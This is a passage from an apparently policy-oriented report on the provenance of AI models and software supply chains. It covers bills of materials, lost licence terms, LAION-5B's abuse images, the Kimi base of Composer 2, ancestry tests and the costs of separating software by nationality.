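Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent such families because both assume one parent and a repeatable process. The claim about one parent is overstated, since an in-toto record can list many inputs. The need for a record from every developer in the family is a more serious difficulty, because many have reasons not to supply one, such as trade secrets, restrictive data licences or fear of lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that reveal one necessary fact and keep the rest private, and they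 expect that regulators or customers would have to demand these statements.

"Chinese model" is also hard to define when a model derives from several others. The DeepSeek model that CrowdStrike tested was built on Llama, an American model, and trained on the outputs of a Chinese one. A ban on Chinese models would allow it if only the base model counted, but exclude it if models used for distillation counted too. If the American agencies are right about distillation, the broader definition would also make several leading Chinese models partly American.

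### What publishers write down

Most information about a model's origin comes from its page on Hugging Face. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of this information a machine can use. They took all public models with more than 100 downloads and generated bills of materials for 97,940 of them, using an open-source tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool reads a model's page and files and scores the bill out of 100.

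| Information in the bill | Share of models |
| --- | --- |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average score was 54.3 and the highest 68.7. Even these scores overstate how much the publishers disclosed, because a fifth of the points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that every bill contained. Publishers named a licence, a dataset and a paper for only 6.5% of the models, and none of the three for 19%.

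The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It left several fields, including intended use, empty for every model, although many Hugging Face pages discuss intended use. Filled fields can also be wrong, and Erfan and colleagues did not check them against any other source. They also do not report how many bills listed a parent model, which is the information a company trying to exclude Chinese models would most need.

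Publishers often leave documentation incomplete for lack of time. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face. Only 22% said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always got in the way of documentation, while about a tenth said the same of secrecy about the base model.

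Publishers and users also differed significantly on where 16 of the 20 kinds of information in the survey belonged. About two-thirds of publishers put training settings in a general "read me" file, while 42% of users expected to find them in a configuration file. Some of the information that an automated audit counts as missing may therefore exist somewhere the tool does not check.

Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had ever traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The main obstacles were information scattered across several sites and undocumented base models. To confirm which base model they were using, most relied on tags, papers or the publisher's reputation, and only 14.7% of users inspected the model itself. When they suspected a flaw in a base model, both groups tended to test their own product instead of identifying related models.

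Ajibode and colleagues received replies from fewer than one in ten of the people they invited. Those who replied were probably more interested in documentation than most, so the true rates may be even lower.

Large customers could ask for better records, but even the US military's main policies do not require them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that these policies cover cybersecurity well but do not require a record linking each release to its datasets, models and software builds. They also lack specific rules for vetting foundation models from outside suppliers. A seller could follow these policies without recording that its product contains a Chinese model.

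### Licence terms that get lost

Information about licence restrictions can be lost as components move downstream. Suppose the customer-service conversations used to fine-tune the Dublin insurer's chatbot came from a university that had released them for research only. If the Brazilian developer then published the fine-tuned model under a permissive licence, the insurer would see only that licence. Courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence applies to models trained on it, and the insurer would not know to ask its lawyers about the restriction.

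In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

In 2024 the group also examined the sources of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80% of the material across all of them came from sources that restricted commercial use. Another study that year covered 14,000 websites whose text is used in training data. It found that within twelve months, the owners of more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used dataset had barred AI developers from collecting them. A record of origin therefore needs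 to include the collection date, because the terms may have changed since then.

Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 364,000 datasets through 1.6 million models to 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the model had restrictive terms but the application had a permissive licence. This may be lawful, because a project's licence may cover only the developer's own code, while the program downloads the model separately under its original terms. But a company that reads only the project's licence would miss the restrictions on the model.

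### LAION-5B and its unknown descendants

The child abuse images linked in LAION-5B show that a record of data can work much better than a record of models. Like LAION-400M, LAION-5B lists links and captions (about 5.8 billion) instead of storing images. Thiel (2023) reported the Stanford Internet Observatory's findings in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

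Thiel's team used software to check the pictures without looking at them. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the software compared the pictures' fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reports more than 3,000 suspected cases, about a third of them confirmed. The figure of 1,008 refers to the confirmed cases.

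LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline on 19 December 2023 but could not recall existing copies. According to LAION (2024), it urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the links themselves. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images certainly held illegal ones, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions.

LAION took eight months to clean the list. It already had fingerprints of the pictures, calculated in March 2023 after Carlini and colleagues showed how attackers could replace the pictures. It compared these fingerprints with about 16 million from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of which had probably stopped working. In August 2024 it published the cleaned dataset, with about 5.5 billion links. Anyone with an old copy, or another dataset derived from it, can delete whatever is missing from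 the new version.

Nothing similar exists for the models. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, found that hundreds of academic projects had used LAION-5B. It names Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as two large image generators that used it, and says there were probably many other commercial users. Those are known only if their developers disclosed their data. Undisclosed use would be hard to detect, because a few thousand pictures among billions leave little trace in a model, and outside researchers generally cannot lawfully keep the pictures to run a test.

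On the day LAION published its cleaned dataset, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the AI company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most popular models trained on LAION-5B, from Hugging Face. By then people had made many other models from it, and copies were still available under other accounts. On the page of one derivative, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted a notice saying that the base model was gone and advising people to use another. A complete record of which models were derived from which would have let Hugging Face find and notify the owners of every derivative on its site.

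### How Composer 2's origin came out

On 19 March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, which had more than a million daily users. The announcement mentioned additional training but did not name the model Anysphere started with.

VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn intercepted and recorded Cursor's network traffic, which showed that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". This pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and to reinforcement learning, a form of further training. Anysphere had blocked such interception for its previous model and soon did so for Composer 2 as well.

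Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the connection the same day. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives a different account, in which Moonshot employees discovered the connection by examining the model. Both groups may have contributed to the discovery. Some Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had no permission to use Kimi, but later deleted the posts.

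On 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss".

Kimi K2.5's public licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor's revenue was far above that threshold, but it had not displayed the name. It is not publicly known whether the agreement with Fireworks replaced this condition.

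Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind the final model came from the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this figure, and it would not show how much of Kimi's behaviour remained. Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named the base model and explained that the company had compared candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted its own code and how efficiently they ran.

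The House Select Committee on China focused its April letter to Anysphere on Composer 2. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company nevertheless used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, this time with the base model known but the additional training data undisclosed. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that by November, SpaceX owned Anysphere, which had told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

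Fynn's discovery depended on a label that Anysphere had failed to hide. If the company had chosen another internal name, its customers would have had to wait for an employee or a supplier to disclose the model's origin. A signature would not have helped them, since Anysphere could truthfully have signed Composer 2 as its own product. A bill of materials would have revealed Kimi only if Anysphere had listed it.

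### Testing a model for its ancestry

Researchers have developed tests that use a model's weights or answers to detect which models it was derived from, so investigators need not rely on labels. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) compares weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models with separate starts should have unrelated weights, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's pattern.

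A tester can judge whether two models are suspiciously similar because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units together with their connections does not change the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, the second should resemble the first no more closely than it resembles shuffled copies of the first. If the tester makes 99 shuffled copies, the chance that an unrelated model matches the original more closely than all of them is 1 in 100.

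Researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models for shared origin and correctly identified every related pair. Someone hiding a copy could defeat this test by shuffling the copied model's units, so the researchers built a second test that first matches units that respond alike. The second test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it could identify which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 the company had used to initialize a smaller model.

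These tests need both models' weights, and Anysphere never released Composer 2's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The same prompts go to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated models. If the suspect's answers match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match the others', the test classifies the two models as related.

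In a trial of more than 600 models, 90–95% of the connections the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. A regulator checking thousands of products, few of them derived from the model in question, would see a larger share of false alarms. The largest models in the trial had 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, and few had received as much further training as Composer 2. The test might well have identified Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2, but the published error rates do not show how likely that was.

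Poorly designed tests can also lead to false accusations. In January 2026 the head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI accused another company, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open model from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in the government's programme to build a national model from scratch, so the charge was serious. The evidence was a similarity of 0.989 (1 is a perfect match) between small sets of weights that adjust signal strength in each model.

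In most models these weights start at 1 and stay fairly close to it. Two unrelated lists of numbers that average 1 and typically vary by 0.1 have a similarity of about 0.99 on this measure, so the result meant very little. The records Upstage kept during training and showed at a public session settled the dispute more convincingly than the comparison of weights, and the company's accuser apologised.

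Distillation is even harder to trace, because the student can start from fresh random weights and share no weights with its teacher. A model's answers offer some clues. For example, DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024, though a model could also pick up that habit from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web. The American agencies' accusations of distillation rest more on account and traffic records at the companies that ran the teacher models, and outsiders cannot inspect those records.

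### The nationality of a contributor

In practice, the Dublin insurer would see two account names and would probably never learn that its model had passed through Brazil and Poland. A GitHub profile has a location field, but users can leave it blank or enter anything. Sigstore confirms that someone controls an email account but does not check identity documents.

A person's name, language and working hours are weak clues to where they are from, as the false identity in the XZ Utils attack showed. They are also unreliable when no one is lying, since an engineer with a Chinese name may be a lifelong Canadian.

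Nationality may also be a poor measure of the risk that exclusion is meant to address, which is that a government could pressure a contributor. That risk depends on where the contributor lives and works, and perhaps on where their relatives live. A French engineer at Alibaba's offices in Hangzhou may be easier for the Chinese government to pressure than a Chinese citizen who has worked in Paris for twenty years. People also change jobs while keeping the same account, so an accurate record of someone's employer can be out of date within a month.

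In October 2024, the Linux project removed about a dozen developers, most with Russian email addresses, from its list of maintainers because of sanctions on Russia. A senior developer later said the restriction applied to people whose employers were under sanctions, and the project offered to restore those who supplied suitable documents.

Asking for identity documents is less effective against a determined state. In 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman who had helped North Koreans use stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. Those companies were hiring paid staff and could check their documents, which few open-source projects do for volunteers.

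Identity checks can work in a small community. Debian, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, has about a thousand official developers and has long relied on them to meet in person, inspect each other's identity documents and sign each other's cryptographic keys. This would be harder on PyPI, which has hundreds of thousands of publishers. Even a genuine passport would not show who will employ its holder a year later.

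## What separation costs and whether it works

A buyer who refuses a component because of its origin still needs a replacement. Governments and companies have already separated parts of the technology supply chain along national lines, which gives some idea of the cost. Many of the people affected found ways around the restrictions, and there is little evidence that any of these separations made users safer.

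### GitHub's restrictions from 2019

In July 2019 GitHub removed access to private projects and paid features for people in Iran, Syria, Cuba, Crimea and other places under US sanctions, though they could still use public code. GitHub based the restrictions on where people lived, not their nationality. In January 2021 it announced that it had received a US government licence to offer its full service in Iran.

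*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan et al., 2024) compared the yearly activity of 156,493 users in four places under the restrictions (Iran, Crimea, Cuba and Syria) and four others (Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong). In 2019, activity grew more slowly than before in Crimea, Cuba and Syria, but not in Iran. In 2020, it rose in all eight places.

The researchers then followed 5,743 Iranians who already had accounts. About 34% stopped contributing during the restrictions, and about 96% of those later returned. These figures probably understate the damage. The researchers had removed anyone with no activity in 2022, so most people who left permanently were missing from the sample. They also identified Iranians by the location on their profiles, which some users presumably changed to avoid the restrictions.

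GitHub was complying with sanctions law rather than trying to make software safer, and the study did not measure security. North Korea was among the sanctioned places, but its hackers have kept publishing malicious packages.

### The blocking of Hugging Face in China

China has blocked Hugging Face since at least 12 September 2023. *Hugging Face Blocked!*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by an anonymous contributor called L-Squared, says the likely reason is that the site offered models that did not comply with China's new rules on generative AI. The authorities may also have wanted developers to use Chinese platforms.

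The block affected some developers much more than others. Researchers at companies and universities often had a legal VPN, a service that routes traffic around such blocks. Independent programmers and beginners often lacked one, and some were afraid to use a VPN after the authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had used one. Draft rules would also have barred companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public from training on data from blocked sites.

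The Chinese alternatives were poor at first. A search for "Llama" on Gitee found about 200 results, compared with over 9,000 on Hugging Face, and companies hesitated to upload models to a competitor's hub. Alibaba's ModelScope then grew quickly. The table combines figures from L-Squared, the Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), the Hangzhou government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) and GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). Most of these figures probably come from Alibaba itself.

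| Date | ModelScope users | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 1 million | – |
| July 2023 | 2 million | Over 1,000 |
| June 2025 | 16 million | Over 70,000 |
| January 2026 | Over 20 million | Over 140,000 |
| March 2026 | 25 million | 170,000 |

The block cannot explain all of this growth, since the number of users had already doubled in the months before September 2023. ModelScope also remains much smaller than Hugging Face.

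Chinese developers also use mirrors, sites that keep copies of Hugging Face's files. According to its documentation, the language library MindNLP can download from five sources, none of which has every model (*Use mirror to download models and datasets*). Some tools now reconnect the separate hubs. *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (Madduri, 2026) describes a download program that works with both Hugging Face and ModelScope.

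The separation was mostly one-way. Chinese companies kept publishing on Hugging Face for foreign users, and their models led the site's downloads in 2025 even though China still blocked the site.

A second large hub reduces dependence on Hugging Face, which helps if either hub fails. But it doesn't make the files safer, because each mirror is another organisation that could alter a model or keep offering a malicious one after Hugging Face has deleted it. The criminal behind the fake Qwen2 models of October 2026 used both hubs.

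### Russian maintainers and the Linux kernel

In October 2024, the Linux project removed eleven Russian developers from its list of kernel maintainers, according to inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)*. The list tells contributors who should review changes to each part of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, made the change, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended it. The removed developers' existing work, much of it drivers for particular hardware, stayed in the kernel.

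The project cited legal compliance and did not accuse the developers of writing harmful code, so its action removed no known security threat.

Little is known about the effects on the kernel. A driver can keep working for years after losing its maintainer, and the loss may become visible only when someone reports a flaw that nobody else knows the hardware well enough to fix. Linux has thousands of other contributors who can take over some of the work, so a small library would probably suffer more from losing its only maintainer.

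### What US sanctions allow

The Linux Foundation explained the legal position three months later in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces US sanctions and keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. The rules also cover unlisted companies if listed parties own 50% or more of them, directly or through other companies. Other sanctions apply to whole countries or regions, such as Iran and Crimea.

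Liability is strict, so a maintainer can break the rules without knowing that a contributor works for a sanctioned company. OFAC has issued no clear guidance on open source, so the Linux Foundation bases its advice on how the rules have worked in similar situations.

Most sanctions programmes exempt "informational materials", which seem to include published source code. The Linux Foundation draws the line roughly as follows:

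- Maintainers can receive an unsolicited fix from a sanctioned company's developer, judge it on technical merit, improve it and add it to the project.
- Discussing the fix with that developer, or asking for a better version, could count as providing a service and should be avoided.
- A change that mainly helps the sanctioned company's own products, such as a driver for its processor, is likely to be a problem.
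- Projects should not sign contributor agreements with sanctioned parties, since these are contracts about intellectual property.

Resubmitting a blocked patch through a friend or a new email address does not make it lawful. The Linux Foundation says blocked changes commonly reappear from another account, so a sanctions rule may lead a known contributor to submit anonymously.

These rules do not cover most Chinese AI developers. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, but that list restricts exports and does not by itself trigger OFAC's rules. Export controls also generally exempt published technology. An American maintainer could usually discuss a fix with a Z.ai engineer, but could not do the same with an engineer at a Russian company on OFAC's list.

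Compliance is probably uneven. Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries* quotes Heather Meeker, an open-source licensing lawyer, as saying that smaller companies usually ignore such regulations because they lack the resources to analyse them.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States removed Huawei and ZTE equipment for security reasons. Under a law passed in 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reimburses smaller telephone and internet companies for replacing it. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the FCC could at first cover about 39.5% of each company's costs, according to Krishnan's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). The FCC borrowed the remaining $3.08 billion in March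 2025 and repaid the loan in 2026 with money from an auction of radio frequencies.

Most companies had until 8 May 2026 to finish their rip-and-replace projects. By mid-June they had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications, up from 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). In the latest updates to the FCC, about 35% of companies reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% reported a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather, and 11% delays with permits or site access.

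Replacing a model file requires no permits or good weather, so removing Chinese models should be faster than removing radio equipment. The funding gap is a more useful warning, because a ban that users cannot afford to obey can leave the banned product in place for years. Both equipment and models can also be hard to trace, but copies of a model are much easier to lose track of. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that one provider paid $11,000 to settle after it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment.

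The FCC measures its performance by how fast it processes claims and how many payments are improper, not by whether the networks are harder to attack. While the removal was under way, the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into several large American carriers. Route Fifty's *Salt Typhoon hackers exploited stolen credentials and a 7-year-old software flaw* (2025) reports that the hackers used valid passwords and an old flaw in equipment from Cisco, an American company.

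Chinese hackers evidently did not need Chinese equipment, but this is a poor test of the removal programme, because the programme mainly covers smaller carriers and nobody can observe what they would have done with more Huawei equipment in place. Removing the equipment takes away one way for China to pressure a supplier, but it does not address stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, which also caused most of the known attacks on AI libraries.

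### Estimates of replacing open-source software

The best-known estimate of what open-source software would cost to replace is *The Value of Open Source Software*, by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024). Wladawsky-Berger (2024) explains their method:

1. They found out which packages companies use, from scans of commercial software and of nearly nine million websites.
2. They counted each package's lines of code and estimated how many hours of work it would take to write them.
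3. They multiplied the hours by programmers' wages around the world.
4. They multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it.

The first three steps give the cost of rewriting everything once, about $4.15 billion (range: $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion). The fourth gives the cost if every company had to rewrite each package for itself, about $8.8 trillion (range: $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion).

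The larger number is a poor guide to the cost of separation. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that if free software vanished, companies would not all write their own, because someone would write each package once and sell it. In an appendix, the researchers estimate the value under that assumption at $177 million. This is less than their estimate of the cost of writing the software once, so it can't be the full cost of replacement either.

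A country or bloc that wanted its own versions would write each package once and share it, so $4.15 billion is the most relevant of these figures. That is less than the approved cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from smaller American networks, but it is probably too low. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) points out that methods based on lines of code ignore maintenance and non-technical work, and the estimate leaves out operating systems, according to The Stack. Rewriting the Python packages would cost only about $55 million, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. But many AI libraries rely on faster code in other languages, and their value also comes from years of testing by users.

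Replacing one library is much easier than replacing them all. The new library can use the existing ones around it, and users can compare its results with those of the old library. If a country replaced everything at once, each new part would have to work with other new parts that few people had tested. Most of the effort might go into finding out why the parts did not work together.

AI coding agents make code cheaper to write. But as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes, someone still has to choose, adapt, verify and maintain it, and estimates based on lines of code leave out most of that work.

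### Reviewing and maintaining 11,508 packages

If a government spent two hours reviewing each of the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted, the work would take about 23,000 hours, or 11 to 12 person-years, not including reviews of later updates.

Two hours would be too short to read a package carefully. The average package has about 27,000 lines of code, and an engineer reviewing code closely reads perhaps 400 lines an hour. At that speed, the 309 million lines would take nearly 390 person-years. In two hours, a reviewer could find out who maintains a package, whether it is still active and whether it has known flaws. Language models can process the code much faster, but people would then have to check the results.

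Keeping separate versions would cost more, because the work recurs with every release. A *fork* is a copy of a project that other people develop separately. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) describes a survey of 567 organisations, which maintained an average of 86 private forks of open-source components each. Each fork took about 60 hours of work per release cycle, mostly to combine the organisation's changes with new versions of the original. The Linux Foundation (2026), which ran the survey and encourages companies to contribute to shared projects, puts the average cost at $258,000 per cycle.

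At the same rate, forking all 11,508 packages would take about 690,000 hours per release cycle, or 345 person-years, and cost roughly $35 million. A large government could afford this but would struggle to hire enough people who knew the code. The estimate assumes that the forks can still take fixes from the original projects. Without those fixes, the forks' maintainers would have to find and repair every flaw themselves.

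### The cost of switching one component

Most companies will face a smaller decision, such as whether to replace one model. The work involved depends on how they use it.

| Component | What the user has to do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model | Connect to another service, adjust the prompts and test again | A cut-off may leave little time |
| Downloaded weights | Install another model, check that it fits the hardware and test again | The new model may be worse at the task |
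| Fine-tuned derivative | Choose a new base model, then repeat the training, compression and tests | The user may not have the training data or settings |
| Core library | Change every program that calls it, or maintain a fork | Other libraries depend on it |

A hosted model is usually the easiest to replace, especially if the user has a gateway such as LiteLLM. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could change to one of its older models. A company without a tested alternative might still have lost days of work.

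For companies that download model weights, price may no longer be the main obstacle to leaving Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, its Ergo model costs about a tenth less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro. This comparison covers only two models and comes from the company that makes one of them, so prices for other work may differ more. Kimi also does better on most public tests, so a company that switched might give up some quality.

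Anysphere's coding model Composer 2 shows why a derivative is harder to replace. To switch from its Chinese base model to another, the company would have to repeat much of its own training, which it says took about three-quarters of the computing work. It would also have to find out whether the same methods worked as well on the new model.

A core library is hardest to replace when its substitute has a different interface. More than 1,000 of the packages that Hu, Wang and colleagues mapped depend directly on Transformers, so such a substitute would force changes in all of them. Valkey avoided this problem when it replaced Redis because it began as a copy of Redis, and existing programs could use it with few changes.

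There is little direct evidence from companies that have left Chinese models. Anysphere has said only that it would explore doing so. The House chairmen estimate in their foreword that replacing derivatives can take months, but they give no example. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that developers mostly add models instead of replacing them, so a company that tries to switch may discover several old ones still in use.

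### What governments can still control

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. If the company deleted every original, most of the derivatives would still work.

Governments have more control over organisations that need something from them. They can require contractors to list their models and punish false statements. Cloud companies can refuse to host a model, and hubs can delete models selectively. According to 404 Media, Hugging Face removed singing voice models that imitated Xi Jinping but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Deletion makes a model harder to find but doesn't affect private copies.

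Developers and their governments can also control future releases. A publisher on Hugging Face can require users to share their email address or accept terms before downloading, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes. A government could require stricter checks or stop a release. These controls become more effective as newer models overtake the weights users already have.

Earlier restrictions on software followed the same pattern. After the United States limited exports to Huawei, Google withdrew support for its mobile services on new Huawei phones. The restriction did not cover the open-source part of Android, which Huawei used in its own operating system, but inno3 concludes that losing Google's support clearly weakened the company. In 2022 the database company MongoDB stopped offering its products, including its hosted service, to customers affected by sanctions on Russia, but it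 could not remove copies that people already ran on their own machines.

A ban will probably work best against large companies that sell to the government and depend on hosted services. Individuals and foreign companies can keep using downloaded weights with little risk of discovery, and criminals have no reason to comply.

### Reviews, reports and patches across borders

Countries that separate their software may also lose each other's help in finding and fixing flaws. An engineer at Alibaba reported Log4Shell, for example, and users in every country benefited from the fix.

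A developer at a sanctioned company can still send an American project a fix for a flaw. But under the Linux Foundation's guidance, the maintainers should not ask that developer how to reproduce the flaw or whether the fix covers every case. They would have to work out the answers themselves or risk releasing an incomplete fix.

Suspending contributors' accounts can also erase records of past code review. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) reports that when GitHub suspended some Russian accounts in 2022, it also removed everything those users had posted, including proposed changes, reports of flaws and comments on other people's code. GitHub gave the affected projects no warning, though it later restored the material. The paper's account relies on one developer's blog post, so it does not show how many projects lost records. Maintainers use these records to find out why a piece of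 code exists, and losing them makes it easier to reintroduce an old mistake.

Countries that stop contributing may also wait longer for help. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 66% of organisations said maintainers respond faster to security issues and bug reports from contributors than from others. This is what the organisations believe, and companies that contribute may get faster responses because they write better reports.

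It is still unclear how much slower repairs become after a separation. Researchers could get better evidence from the kernel removals by measuring how long bug reports and patches for the affected drivers waited before and after October 2024. They could then compare the change with that in similar drivers whose maintainers stayed.
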